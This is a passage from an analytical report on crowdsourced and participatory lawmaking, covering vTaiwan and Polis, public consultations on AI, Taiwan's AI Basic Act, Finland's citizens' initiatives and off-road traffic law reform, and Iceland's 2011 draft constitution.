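Finally, Polis does not give extra weight to underrepresented groups, as pollsters do. Organisers can try to recruit a balanced group, as g0v did with its advertisements, but Gelauff found that about nine in ten participants came only once and that a typical first visit lasted about four minutes. Organisers also have a lot of influence. In Gelauff's data, they typically wrote 23 statements before the conversation opened, and they rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. Of the statements that people voted on, 82% drew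 more agreement than disagreement, so finding some common ground is not much of an achievement in itself.

### The 26 cases

On its own page, g0v counted 26 vTaiwan cases up to the end of February 2018 and claimed that 80% of them, or about 21, had led to "decisive government action". Almost every account of vTaiwan repeats these figures, but the page describes only three cases and does not define the phrase. A generous definition would include the alcohol bill, since the government drafted it and sent it to parliament. The clearest successes are the Uber rules and the "fintech sandbox" law, which lets companies try out new financial services on a small scale without meeting all the usual regulations.

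g0v counted 26 vTaiwan discussions, not 26 laws, but later accounts have claimed more. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, wrote that 200,000 people had helped to craft 26 pieces of national legislation, and *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) also credits vTaiwan with contributing to 26. In January 2020, Tang told Noveck's team that the number was still 26 and that a few had moved from draft to law, which implies that others had not.

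The figure of 200,000 people is doubtful too. It implies an average of about 7,700 people per case, but even the highest count for Uber, the most famous case, is just over 4,000. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020, which is a more likely source of the number.

Critics inside Taiwan worried less about the count than about the government having no obligation to act on the results. Jason Hsu, who helped to create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" in 2018. C. L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that if the government ignored the results, people would see the process as "openwashing", a pretence of openness. Hsu later said that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018, and that legislators did not take it seriously.

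vTaiwan's own records broadly support Hsu on the decline. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, who belong to the community, list at least seven topics for 2017, none for 2018, electric scooters for 2019 and open parliament for 2020. The next topic on the list is from 2023.

### Why officials stopped using it

vTaiwan had depended from the start on a minister who wanted it. The Computational Democracy Project, which looks after Polis, describes attendance by staff of the relevant agencies as mandatory, and Tang told Noveck that a minister's main job was to make sure the right officials showed up. But nobody had to act on what they heard. A draft Digital Communications Act, itself a product of vTaiwan, would have obliged the Cabinet to respond to forums of this kind. It did not pass. Tang blamed a technicality, since the president had by then promised a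 digital ministry and the clause gave the duty to the Cabinet instead. The ministry opened in 2022 with Tang as its first head. Yet in 2025 vTaiwan was operating without direct government support, so the new ministry had not given it the formal role that Tang had expected.

Officials also had an alternative in Join, a government website for petitions and comments that started a few months after vTaiwan and borrowed much of its method. Participating agencies must respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures. By 2020 Join had attracted more than 10 million visitors in a country of 23 million, and its users were older and less technical than vTaiwan's. The government had also trained civil servants as "participation officers", who ran meetings much like vTaiwan's. By January 2020 they had handled 60 cases, more than twice vTaiwan's total, at a rate of about two a month.

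Tang saw the decline as a success because vTaiwan had tested a method that the government then adopted. This view has merit, and the outcome was better than Hsu's remarks suggest. But the government's adoption of the method also moved control from volunteers to officials. Participation officers voted on which two cases to take each month, so the government could decide which questions the public would discuss.

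Other causes were more ordinary. vTaiwan had mostly dealt with the digital economy, and Kao and others thought it would never matter to the wider public unless it took on subjects such as pensions. Tang thought it worked best when ministers knew almost nothing about a subject, which is seldom true for long. vTaiwan also relied on unpaid work. Cui writes that members drifted away after 2019, and Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* adds that the pandemic stopped in-person meetings.

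### Consultations on AI

Money from OpenAI helped revive vTaiwan. In May 2023 the company announced a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to influence how AI behaves. vTaiwan and Chatham House, a British research institute, jointly won one of the grants. They wanted to build a database of AI policies and risk guidelines that governments and companies could consult and the public could keep updating.

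Participants voted on Polis and then met to discuss the most divisive statements. They agreed that AI systems should be more sensitive to cultural differences, that governments should encourage open-source AI, and that the public should be able to examine matters such as source code and training topics. At the meetings, they concluded that Taiwan's data protection law was inadequate for AI. These are mostly value judgements, though whether it is wise to release the most capable models as open source is partly a technical question. Cui found that many participants lacked the technical knowledge to contribute, and that consulting experts first might discourage others from taking part. Participants also doubted that AI developers would take their views seriously. Cui mentions no change that OpenAI made as a result.

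Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used Polis in the same year to write principles for a model. According to Gelauff, it recruited a representative sample of about 1,000 US adults, which avoided the worst of the self-selection in vTaiwan's surveys. In a 2023 conversation on SayIt, Tang presented the exercise as a continuation of vTaiwan's approach. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, but its own staff wrote the longer constitution that it published for Claude in January 2026. TIME's *Audrey Tang* describes the Alignment Assemblies, a series of online forums on AI that Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, held in 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules in response. In all these exercises the developer made the decisions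 and was free to ignore the result.

vTaiwan's best chance to influence a law on AI came with Taiwan's AI Basic Act. The government published a draft in July 2024. Hersey (2024), in *For better lawmaking, should humans elect AI bots as lawmakers?*, reports that vTaiwan had contributed to it, but does not identify what it contributed. That December, vTaiwan and the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the island's internet addresses, held a consultation on what the law should cover. Yang and Bachmann, who advised the organisers, report that 104 people voted on Polis and that 44 came to a workshop in Taipei, some of whom had not voted online. The software found five opinion groups, which works out at about 20 people each. At the workshop, people voted on the most divisive statements, heard from members of different groups and voted again, so that the organisers could see who had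 changed their minds.

The organisers did not select the participants and collected no demographic data, so no one can tell whom they represented. vTaiwan's events generally draw about 50 people, mostly well-educated and between 20 and 40 years old, and five to seven active volunteers run them. In March 2025 vTaiwan presented its findings to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission. Cui told People Powered that some of them had appeared in the commission's recommendations on the bill, but that vTaiwan had no figures on how many policies it had shaped.

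Taiwan promulgated the Act on January 14, 2026, and no provision in it can be clearly traced to vTaiwan. Its seven principles include privacy and transparency, which vTaiwan's participants had also wanted, but the seven largely match principles the OECD had already set out. MediaLaws' *Taiwan's AI Basic Act* attributes the law's shape to Taiwan's tradition of state support for industry and its wish to be indispensable in AI as well as in computer chips. Where existing laws conflict with the Act, it gives priority to innovation as long as its basic principles are met. It also offers subsidies and tax incentives, and exempts research and development from its rules on liability for high-risk AI.

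Taiwan's basic law on AI has no penalties, no independent supervisor and no rights that citizens can enforce in court. It requires warnings on high-risk AI but leaves the digital ministry to decide what counts as high-risk. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a campaign group, compared it to a white paper on industrial development, and noted that Taiwan's basic laws on education and indigenous peoples do grant rights. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights called it "a castle in the air without stairs". Regulators have until January 2028 to write the detailed rules, so the public may still have a say in the parts of the law that will matter most.

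## Finland's citizens' initiatives and its crowdsourced traffic law

Finland has tried two ways of involving the public in lawmaking. Under its citizens' initiative, in force since March 2012, 50,000 voters who sign a proposal within six months can oblige parliament to consider it. The initiative is now a routine part of Finnish politics and has changed a few laws. In 2013 the Ministry of the Environment asked the public to help it reform the law on off-road traffic, which covers snowmobiles and other motor vehicles away from roads. This experiment ran only once and did not lead to a new law.

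### From signatures to parliament

An initiative can be a finished bill, with legal text and reasons, or a request that the government start drafting one. *Citizens’ initiatives in Finland and Estonia* (Saar, Pekonen and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The organisers write the proposal however they like. The Ministry of Justice checks that it is complete and lawful, but does not judge its merits. People then sign on paper or on the ministry's website, where they prove who they are with a bank login or something equally secure. An initiative needs signatures from about 1.1% of the electorate. A state agency compares the signatures with the population register, and the organisers have a year to hand the initiative to parliament. They must also declare any support worth 1,500 euros or more, which makes it harder for a company to finance a campaign in secret.

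Nobody can change the text of an initiative once people have begun to sign it. An initiative therefore counts as open drafting only if its organisers wrote it in the open beforehand, and the state's website has no tool for this.

Parliament has only a limited duty to consider an initiative. *Citizens' initiative*, a guide by the Finnish parliament (Eduskunta), explains that members debate it once and refer it to a committee, which must let the organisers speak but may then stop work on it without recommending anything. Government bills take priority. Any initiative still waiting at the end of the four-year term lapses, and its organisers have to collect 50,000 signatures again. Saar and colleagues calculate that the Finnish parliament took 451 days on average to process an initiative and finished only about one in ten within six months. Estonia, which requires 1,000 signatures, gives its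 parliament six months to decide, and the average there was about 130 days.

### Open Ministry, copyright and marriage

Open Ministry, a volunteer association, tried to add the drafting stage that the official system lacked. It built a website where people could propose laws and work on them together, and volunteers with legal training helped turn the ideas into bills. Its tool for collecting signatures was ready before the government's, which pressured the Ministry of Justice to finish its own.

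The association's best-known bill would have reformed copyright law by reducing the penalties for small-scale file sharing and allowing more copying for purposes such as parody and teaching. It gathered more than 50,000 signatures in 2013, but parliament rejected it the following year.

The campaign for equal marriage did much better. Its initiative reached parliament in December 2013 with three bills to open marriage to same-sex couples and adjust related laws. It had 166,851 signatures, which Finland.fi, the country's official information site, still lists as the record. After long hearings, the Law Committee narrowly recommended rejecting all three bills. The majority mainly opposed their aims, but also objected that ministries would have to work out which other laws needed to change.

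To address the second objection, eight members of the committee proposed passing only the change to the Marriage Act, delaying its effect until March 2017, and telling the government to prepare the other amendments in the meantime. Parliament adopted this plan in December 2014. The citizens' text settled the principle, and professional drafters had more than two years to fit it to the rest of the law.

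That approach would have been harder to use for copyright. Marriage equality was a yes-or-no question on which most members of parliament already had an opinion. The copyright bill consisted of many separate compromises between artists, publishers and users, in a field where EU law limits what a national parliament can do. It also had less than a third as many signatures. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that volunteers could write a long technical statute.

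A third initiative succeeded because officials, rather than volunteers, had written it. In 2015 the Ministry of Justice drafted a Maternity Act that would let the female partner of a woman who gave birth after fertility treatment be confirmed as the child's other mother, but the government never sent it to parliament. Campaigners copied the draft word for word, collected 55,707 signatures, and submitted it themselves. Parliament passed it with some changes in February 2018. The public added political pressure to a bill that already had the benefit of officials' expertise.

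### How many initiatives become law

By the end of 2023, Finns had launched 1,511 citizens' initiatives. Parliament had received 73 of them and approved seven, some with amendments. By May 2024, Finns had launched more than 1,600 and submitted 82 to parliament, which had accepted eight at least in part. Eduskunta's *Asiat, joiden käsittely on päättynyt valtiopäivillä 2026* (2026), a running count of business completed in the 2026 session, lists two initiatives, both rejected.

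Parliament can approve an initiative without enacting a law. Only three of the first seven approved initiatives were bills: the marriage and maternity laws and an amendment to the Abortion Act. The other four asked the government to draft legislation. Parliament approved one of these, on banning female genital mutilation, in 2020, but no government had introduced a bill by the end of 2023.

Initiatives that only ask for a law to be drafted depend on the coalition in power. In MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, the parliamentary group leaders of two governing parties said that a government cannot start drafting a law on which its own parties disagree. According to Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 32/2025 vp* (2025), the minutes of a March 2025 sitting, parliament voted 125 to 49 for an initiative against "conversion therapy", which aims to change a person's sexual orientation. The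 initiative only asked for a law to be drafted, so the vote did not itself change the law. In the same year, governing parties deliberately delayed acting on an initiative that parliament had accepted.

A divided coalition can help an initiative that contains a finished bill. Saar and colleagues cite research by Jäske and Setälä, who found that initiatives were more likely to pass when they split the governing parties or mattered little to the government's programme. Party leaders also tend to let members vote as they please on initiatives. Citizens who can write the full legal text therefore have an advantage, which is the strongest argument for a service like Open Ministry.

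Campaigners have also lost a lot of work because unfinished initiatives lapse. An initiative to classify peat as renewable energy lapsed at the end of the previous term, and Demokraatti's *Turvealoite etenee eduskuntaan* (2026) reports that a new one on peat passed 50,000 signatures in June 2026. In October, Lindgren complained in *Eduskunta rapauttaa demokratiaa* (2026) that an initiative on euthanasia was about to lapse, and asked why anyone should sign if politicians were not interested.

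The same could happen to an initiative that calls for tighter regulation of data centres and a charge based on the resources they use. KU (2026), a left-wing newspaper, reported in mid-September that the initiative had gained 10,000 signatures in less than a day. Suomenmaa's *Datakeskusten sääntelyä vaativa kansalaisaloite etenee eduskuntaan* (2026) reported two days later that it had reached 50,000. With an election due in spring 2027, parliament has much less time than it usually takes to consider an initiative, though the organisers may hold this one back until the new parliament meets.

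Even a rejected initiative can have some effect. Of the 73 initiatives submitted by the end of 2023, 23 led parliament to pass a resolution, often one asking the government to look into the problem. After an earlier euthanasia initiative, for example, parliament required the government to appoint a group of experts. This counts as uptake, although it falls short of what the signatories asked for.

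### Did it raise trust?

Finns like the initiative. In surveys cited by Saar and colleagues, the share who had signed at least one rose from 35% in 2015 to 61% in 2023. It was 87% among people aged 25 to 34, and the differences between educational groups were small. In the 2023 survey, 70% agreed that the initiative had improved Finnish democracy. In its 2017 evaluation, *Arviomuistio kansalaisaloitemenettelyn toiminnasta ja mahdollisista uudistustarpeista*, the Ministry of Justice called the initiative a successful reform and saw no need to change its main principles.

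But approving of the procedure is different from trusting the parliament that runs it. The share of people who disagreed that the initiative had improved democracy rose from 17% in 2015 to 29% in 2023, though the figures come from different surveys. More direct evidence on trust comes from the first initiative to reach parliament, which sought to abolish fur farming. Researchers found that its supporters trusted political institutions less after parliament rejected it. People who organised later initiatives were most unhappy about long delays, lapsed proposals and, to some extent, dismissive members of parliament.

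Trust therefore seems to depend on how parliament treats a proposal, and a procedure that invites many proposals but passes few could easily reduce trust. Only 28% of respondents in 2023 knew that initiatives expire when the parliamentary term ends, so many signatories may be disappointed.

### The off-road traffic law

The Ministry of the Environment began its experiment after a bill to reform the off-road traffic law failed. It worked with parliament's Committee for the Future and a team led by Stanford researcher Tanja Aitamurto. Aitamurto, who designed the process, gives the fullest account of it in *Collective Intelligence in Law Reforms* and is unusually frank about how it failed.

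In the first phase, the ministry asked people what was wrong with the existing law. It set ten topics, including safety, age limits for riders and how officials establish routes, and published background information and questions on them. The organisers analysed the replies to choose 34 narrower topics for the second phase, in which they asked for solutions. People could post ideas, comment on other people's, and vote them up or down. They needed a working email address but could hide their names, and most did.

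In the third phase, participants scored, ranked and compared random samples of the ideas, completing 230 evaluations. Separately, a panel of experts from several countries judged how effective, practical, cheap and fair each idea was.

| Stage of involvement | Number |
|---|---|
| Visitors to the site | about 7,000 |
| Registered participants | about 700 |
| People who posted ideas | about 175 |
| Ideas posted | about 500 |
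| Ideas left after merging duplicates | 250 |
| Comments | about 4,000 |
| Votes | about 25,000 |

The 700 participants were few compared with Finland's estimated 100,000 snowmobile owners, but normally only about 15 people, most of them civil servants and professional lobbyists, handle a Finnish law at the drafting stage. The participants came from every main region and included reindeer herders, fishermen, landowners, environmentalists, and people worried about noise and safety. But *Participants’ Motivation Factors and Profile In Crowdsourced Law Reform* (Aitamurto and Landemore, 2015) found that the typical participant was an educated man in full-time work with a strong interest in the subject. Many said they took part out of civic duty or to learn from others, as well as to influence the law.

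### Why no law came of it

The reform was unfinished when Finland held parliamentary elections in 2015, and in a 2016 paper Aitamurto described it as frozen. She attributed this partly to a conflict between how crowds and ministries work.

A ministry usually hears from a few organisations whose lawyers submit something close to a complete bill, which they have checked against other laws, in this case including the Road Traffic Act and the Nature Conservation Act. Officials know what each organisation wants and which parties are close to it, so they can judge what a concession will gain them. The crowd instead sent hundreds of fragments, some one sentence long and some the length of an essay. Most contributors did not consider how an idea would affect other laws. Because contributors were anonymous, officials could not tell whose interests they would damage by rejecting an idea. In Aitamurto's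 view, the politicians who had started the process did not know what to do with the results.

This explains why the ideas were hard to use, but less clearly why the reform stopped. The earlier bill had failed without crowdsourcing, and the dispute between riders and landowners would have divided any government. A change of government alone has also been enough to end other reforms, as it did with Taiwan's alcohol bill. The form of the contributions probably mattered more than their number. The 250 ideas were not an overwhelming amount, but the Finnish ministry had no draft to attach them to, whereas Brazilians had commented on the draft Marco Civil article by article.

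Some of the ideas also involved choices that analysis could not settle. Participants proposed almost every rule on whether officials should be able to route a snowmobile trail across private land, from an absolute veto for the landowner to no veto at all. Language models could now sort 250 ideas in minutes, which removes much of the labour that Aitamurto worried about in 2016. They could identify five proposed rules on consent, but somebody with authority would still have to pick one.

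### Five principles, tested on the traffic law

In another article on the experiment, Aitamurto and the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed five qualities for a crowdsourced policy process: inclusiveness, accountability, transparency, modularity and synthesis. The traffic law did well on the qualities related to collecting ideas but badly on those related to using them.

The experiment made it easy for far more people to take part than ordinary drafting does, but the participants were not representative. Aitamurto argues that this does little harm when a government is collecting ideas, because an idea's quality doesn't depend on who suggests it, but that it makes voting on ideas misleading. Most of the people who evaluated the ideas were snowmobile enthusiasts, so their ranking reflected what enthusiasts liked. The distinction between collecting ideas and voting on them is useful,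 though it works better for facts than for proposals such as letting residents of Lapland ride wherever they want in their own county. Such a proposal is largely a preference, so officials need to know how many people share it and who would be worse off.

The process was transparent in that participants could read and answer each other's ideas, and the ministry explained the law it wanted to change. But some participants represented organisations, and anonymity made it difficult to know which ones. This was a minor problem for a law on snowmobiles, but it could be more serious in a consultation on AI, where a developer could post under many names.

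Modularity means dividing the work into pieces small enough for a volunteer to handle, and synthesis means putting the pieces back together. The experiment's 34 headings achieved modularity by letting a person contribute one useful sentence about one problem, which made synthesis harder because officials received separate sentences. The two evaluations were supposed to produce the synthesis, but they partly contradicted each other and, in Aitamurto's judgement, mainly revealed further disagreements about what the law should do.

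Accountability, meaning that the organisers answer to the participants for what they do with the contributions, was the weakest point. The ministry alone decided how and when to use the ideas, and because it produced no bill, participants could not see which ideas had influenced it. The organisers of a citizens' initiative at least have a right to speak to a committee.

Aitamurto considered asking the public to edit a draft instead, which would give officials contributions in a form they can use. She found two American attempts. Mike Gatto, a California legislator, put bills online in 2014 and 2015, and the White House did the same in 2015 with rules for buying information technology. Hardly anybody took part in either. Brazil's experience suggests that people will comment on a draft if they already care about the subject, but editing legal text puts off many who would happily describe a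 problem.

### Knowledge that officials lacked

The best contributions came from people who had local knowledge. One pointed out that if vehicles were to use the edges of fields, landowners would have to mark where they grew Christmas trees, or riders would destroy the trees. Another suggested using existing GPS records of snowmobile journeys to estimate how much traffic a new rule would affect. Contributions like these took a few minutes to make, and a civil servant in Helsinki might never have thought to ask for them.

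For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the knowledge of people who would have to cope when a model causes harm. Engineers at a water company or a hospital know how long they take to notice an attack and what information they need in the first hours. Those facts are directly relevant to what an AI developer should have to report and how fast. People who use models all day at work also see failures that a company's tests miss. US agencies already receive such practical facts from lay people who comment on technical rules.

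A snowmobile rider can see the trail, but almost nobody outside an AI developer can see how it tests a model or protects its weights. The people who know whether a company follows its own safety framework are mostly its employees, who may risk their jobs by describing what they have seen. Anonymity would help them more than it helped the riders, but the ministry would need to check that contributors really work there, or companies could use the same channel to praise themselves. A note about Christmas trees is harmless to publish, but a user's account of how to get round a model's safeguards may not be. A ministry that copied the Finnish site would have to screen for such posts before publication.

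## Iceland's draft constitution of 2011

In 2011 a council of 25 Icelanders wrote a new constitution and posted successive drafts online so that the public could propose changes. Two-thirds of voters backed the result in an advisory referendum in 2012, but parliament never put the bill to a vote, and the constitution of 1944 is still in force. Researchers have traced the public's influence on the wording more closely in Iceland than in Brazil, Taiwan or Finland.

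### From the bank collapse to the referendum

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008. The crisis hurt most of the island's 320,000 people, and protesters banging pots and pans forced out the government. Social Democrats and Left-Greens replaced it, won the election of April 2009, and took up constitutional reform. The existing constitution dated from Iceland's break with Nazi-occupied Denmark. *The Anatomy of Constitution Making* (Gylfason, 2017) describes it as a provisional text modelled on Denmark's constitution of 1849. Gylfason was a member of the council that drafted the 2011 constitution.

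*Does Public Participation Really Matter?* (Hudson, 2017) gives the fullest account of what followed. In November 2009 a group of activists called the Anthill brought 1,500 people together for a day to discuss the nation's values. They picked 1,200 at random from the voters' register and chose the other 300 to represent business and civil society. The government then appointed seven experts to do the preparatory work for a new constitution. The experts and the Anthill held a second one-day forum in November 2010, for about 950 people. The experts published its conclusions with background material and two complete draft constitutions. This 700-page collection became the council's main source.

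Voters elected the 25 drafters later that month from 522 candidates. The law barred the president, ministers and members of parliament from standing, and required those elected to follow only their own convictions. In January 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election because of faults in the ballots and polling booths. Hjörtur Hjartarson, a campaigner for the draft, points out in *Landlægur misskilningur um þjóðaratkvæðagreiðslu* (Víkurfréttir, 2026) that nobody suspected fraud and that the judges refused a recount. Some commentators thought the decision was political, since the Independence Party, which had led the government during the crash, had appointed many of the judges. Parliament got around the ruling by appointing the winners itself. One declined, and the next candidate took the seat.

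The council sat from April 1 to July 29, 2011. It streamed its meetings, published the minutes, and released a new draft after most meetings. Anyone could post a proposal on its website, where council members and other readers discussed it. One member compared the method to programming, in which a team tests a program repeatedly to find bugs early. The council approved the final text unanimously.

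The government wanted to hold the referendum alongside the presidential election of June 2012, but the Independence and Progressive parties filibustered until that was impossible. Icelanders voted in October instead, on one question about the draft as a whole and five about disputed points, such as the ownership of natural resources, the status of the national church, and the electoral system. The draft won 66.9% of the vote on a turnout of about half. Referendums in 2010 and 2011 on debts from the bank crash had turnouts of 63% and 75%.

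Under the 1944 constitution, the bill had to pass parliament twice, with an election in between. With an election due in spring 2013, the government never brought the bill to a vote. Margrét Tryggvadóttir, a member of parliament, tried to save it by attaching its full text to a shorter constitutional amendment bill. Her proposal, *Breytingartillaga við frumvarp til stjórnarskipunarlaga um breytingu á stjórnarskrá lýðveldisins Íslands*, would have replaced the shorter bill's first two articles with a preamble and ten chapters. Parliament dissolved without adopting the proposal.

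### Tracing proposals into the text

The council received 323 proposals through its website. Hudson set aside those that came from foreigners or only paid compliments, which left 311 from 204 people. The nine most active participants, all men, wrote 24% of them. About three-quarters of all participants were men, and an Icelandic scholar whom Hudson cites estimated that 80% were between 40 and 65. Though few in number, the proposals came to about 130 for every 100,000 voters, compared with 88 in a similar exercise in Brazil in 1988 and 67 in South Africa in 1996.

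To measure how many proposals the council took up, Hudson used software to mark every change of wording between successive drafts. He then read each proposal in machine translation, with the help of a dictionary, and looked for matching changes. He counted a proposal as successful if it made a specific demand or complaint and the council afterwards changed the text accordingly. Twenty-nine proposals, or 9.3%, met this test, though the council never adopted anyone's exact wording.

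The right to use the internet is the clearest example of a successful public proposal. On June 21 a participant posted a proposal that cited a recent United Nations report on internet access as a human right. Three days later the right was in the draft. Another participant welcomed it that day and asked for uncensored access, and the draft of July 12 guaranteed "unrestricted access". Other proposals led the council to add bans on conscription and genetic discrimination, protection for animals, and a requirement that the government keep and publish minutes of its meetings.

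The test has several weaknesses. Hudson's list contains 29 proposals but only 27 distinct changes, because two people asked for the ban on conscription and two others asked to lower the number of signatures needed for a popular initiative. Some changes came long after the proposals they were matched to, when the idea could have come from somewhere else. For example, Hudson credits a proposal of April 18 for clauses protecting soil and vegetation that first appeared more than two months later. Hudson replies that the council had few other influences because parties and lobbies had stayed away, but it also had the forum's conclusions, the experts' 700 pages, and its own members' opinions. With 311 proposals on nearly every part of the constitution, a few were also bound to match later changes by chance, and Hudson does not estimate how many.

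Hudson checked the list with several council members. They could not recall every item but thought it a fair reconstruction, and none rejected an entry, though Hudson concedes that they had an interest in appearing responsive. One participant would not take full credit for a change that Hudson had attributed to them. The list may also be too short, because it leaves out ideas that reached the council through social media and proposals that influenced its discussions without matching a particular edit. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower than 9.3%, but the figure is more informative than the 49% of comments reflected in Brazil's Marco Civil, because that count included comments that agreed with the draft.

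### Rights and institutions

Success depended heavily on the subject. The table regroups Hudson's counts, in which a proposal on several subjects appears once under each.

| Subject | Proposals | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 133 | 19 | 14% |
| Parliament, the executive, courts and elections | 168 | 3 | 2% |
| Everything else | 103 | 7 | 7% |

Hudson then used a probit model to estimate how each feature of a proposal affected its chance of success, holding the other features constant. A proposal on rights was about 16 percentage points more likely to succeed than one on institutions. Contrary to Hudson's expectation, proposals from organised groups, about a tenth of the total, did no better than those from individuals. Later proposals did slightly worse. Each additional council member who commented on a proposal raised its chances by one or two percentage points, though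 members presumably commented on ideas that already interested them.

The success rates depend a little on how the proposals are grouped. "Everything else" includes direct democracy, where four of 23 proposals succeeded, a higher rate than for rights. Even if those counted as proposals on institutions, the rate for institutions would be only 4%. A study of Egypt's 2012 constitution, which the drafters also posted online for comment, likewise found that articles on rights were more likely to change in response to the public.

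Hudson's explanation is that rights can be added one at a time. The council could extend the ban on discrimination to another group without changing the rest of the text. A new electoral system, however, takes seats from somebody, requires changes to other articles, and competes with every other proposed system. Rules for frontier AI contain both kinds of provision. Drafters could add whistleblower protection without changing much else, but a law can have only one computing threshold, and any figure will exempt some companies and bind others.

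Self-selection probably influenced the result too. One council member, Katrín Oddsdóttir, wrote that the people who took part online cared more about free speech and the internet than Icelanders in general. In the internet clauses, which are the best-documented example of uptake, participants may therefore have gotten something that the wider public might not have asked for.

Hudson gives two main reasons why the council listened to the public. Its members had no party programme to carry out and few lobbyists to consult, so they needed the public for information. They also hoped that visible public support would give the draft some of the legitimacy they lacked after the court annulled their election. One member said there was "really no cost in considering sensible suggestions".

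### Was the council's text better than the experts'?

To judge whether the changes improved the constitution, Landemore (2020), in *When public participation matters*, compared the council's text with the expert committee's drafts. Both groups wrote whole constitutions for the same country at about the same time, so Landemore treats the case as a "quasi-natural experiment", in which differences between the texts should reflect differences in how they were written. Landemore found the council's text "marginally but significantly better" on some crucial points. Landemore (2017) compared only the articles on religious rights, found the council's version slightly more liberal, and attributed this to the open process.

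Hudson's list partly supports that attribution, because two of the 29 proposals concerned religion. After the first, in April, the council moved the articles on religion into the chapter on human rights and extended their protection to a wider range of organisations. After the second, in July, it deleted a clause on state protection of religious groups. If Hudson matched these correctly, some of the difference came from the public.

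But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the public's contribution, because the two groups differed in other ways. The council had 25 members instead of seven, and voters had chosen them. Above all, the council had the experts' drafts when it began. People who revise a competent draft for four months should improve it at least slightly, even without public comments.

Calling a draft better also requires a standard. Landemore's book *Open Democracy* assesses the draft by how many individual rights it protects and how far it expresses democratic principles. *Landemore: Open Democracy, part 9*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, calls these criteria formal and arbitrary, and finds it odd to let experts grade an exercise meant to involve non-experts. The complaint is fair, but the constitution never took effect, so only its text can be judged.

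Other scholars also judged the text favourably. Just before the referendum, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compared the draft with national constitutions from 1789 onwards. It contained 31 of the 74 rights on their list, up from 24 in the 1944 constitution, and gave citizens a larger part in government than almost any other. Their statistical model predicted it would last 60 years, while the median constitution lasts 19. But a constitution can list a right that no court enforces. The evidence shows the council went slightly further than the experts in a direction that liberal constitutional scholars favour. Readers who want a short constitution with few promises could reasonably prefer an expert draft.

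### Elster's case for drafting in private

Hudson lists the political theorist Jon Elster among the sceptics of open constitution-making. In Elster's ideal process, which is shaped like an hourglass, drafters consult widely before they begin, a small group writes the text in private, and the public then debates it and votes on it.

The argument is that negotiators compromise less readily in front of an audience. People find it embarrassing to abandon a position they have defended in public, and an open session rewards speeches to supporters more than concessions to opponents. In private, a delegate can suggest a compromise, hear what is wrong with it, and drop it without embarrassment. The convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors for this reason, and James Madison reportedly said later that it could not have reached agreement in public. Elster accepts that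 delegates without an audience can trade favours instead of giving reasons. Wide consultation at the start and end of the process is meant to limit that.

Iceland's process also involved the public before the drafting, through the forums, and after it, through the referendum. It departed from Elster's model only by drafting in public. The result counts against Elster on one point, since the 25 council members still agreed unanimously within four months. Yet they had little to bargain over. No member answered to a party, and the council could leave some of the hardest disputes to others, as when it let ordinary law settle the status of the national church. Elster's negotiators are groups that can each block a constitution. In Iceland those groups were the parties in parliament, and they did not take part in the drafting.

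Comparisons across countries are inconclusive. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, whose work Hudson cites, found that constitutions made with more participation led to more democratic government, especially when people took part early. This fits the top half of Elster's hourglass. But Saati, who studied countries emerging from war or dictatorship, found that more participation was associated with worse democratic performance.

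### The lawyers' objections

Many Icelandic lawyers and politicians rejected the draft on its merits. *Constitutional Crowdsourcing to reconcile Demos and Aristos* (Abat i Ninet, 2017) presents the dispute as a trial between the people and the elite. In its account, the critics called the draft unrealistic, unenforceable and foreign to Iceland's legal tradition. They warned that judges could no longer rely on past decisions to interpret an entirely new text, so nobody would know for some years what the law was. They also thought the drafters had paid too much attention to human rights and too little to other parts of the constitution.

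The objection about tradition is the weakest. Elkins and colleagues found that the draft was based on the 1944 constitution and kept its unusual balance between a president, a prime minister and parliament. The draft also kept 22 of the 24 rights they counted in the old text, so courts could have continued to use much of their case law.

The criticism that the draft was vague has more merit. Elkins and colleagues noted that it let voters propose bills to parliament but did not clearly state whether parliament had to do more than vote on them.

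Others object to the people who wrote the text. Guðmundsdóttir (2026), in *Stóra Stjórnarskrármálið*, complains that the drafters were mainly celebrities and well-known activists, chosen while the country was still in shock. An election with 522 candidates and no parties will probably favour such people, because voters pick names they recognise. The draft's supporters answer that the voters chose the council and then approved its work, and that the parties and the economic elite betrayed them. Both sides can be right, since a referendum can show that people want a new constitution along these lines but not that each clause will work in court.

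### Why parliament let it die

Weaknesses in the text are the least important reason the draft was not adopted. Parliament had the power to amend it substantially, and some council members had expected it to. If parliament had wanted a new constitution but disliked the drafting, it would have sent the draft to lawyers, much as Finland's parliament did with the marriage initiative.

Economic recovery explains more of the draft's failure. By the time of the referendum, four years after the crash, the economy was improving and reform seemed less urgent. Icelanders still supported the draft, though. A poll in January 2017 found 58% in favour of it and 66% in favour of constitutional reform, much as in 2011. In the April 2013 election, the governing parties fell from 34 of parliament's 63 seats to 16, while the Independence and Progressive parties, which had filibustered the referendum, won a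 combined 38. Icelanders had therefore elected the draft's opponents after approving it in the referendum. In Chile, by contrast, voters rejected the proposed constitution itself in 2022.

Even if the old parliament had passed the bill in its last weeks, the new one would almost certainly have rejected it, and Iceland requires both to agree. Denmark also requires two parliaments to agree, and then a referendum in which at least 40% of the whole electorate votes yes. The Icelandic draft would have failed that test too, because about half the electorate voted and two-thirds of those voters said yes, which is only about a third of the electorate.

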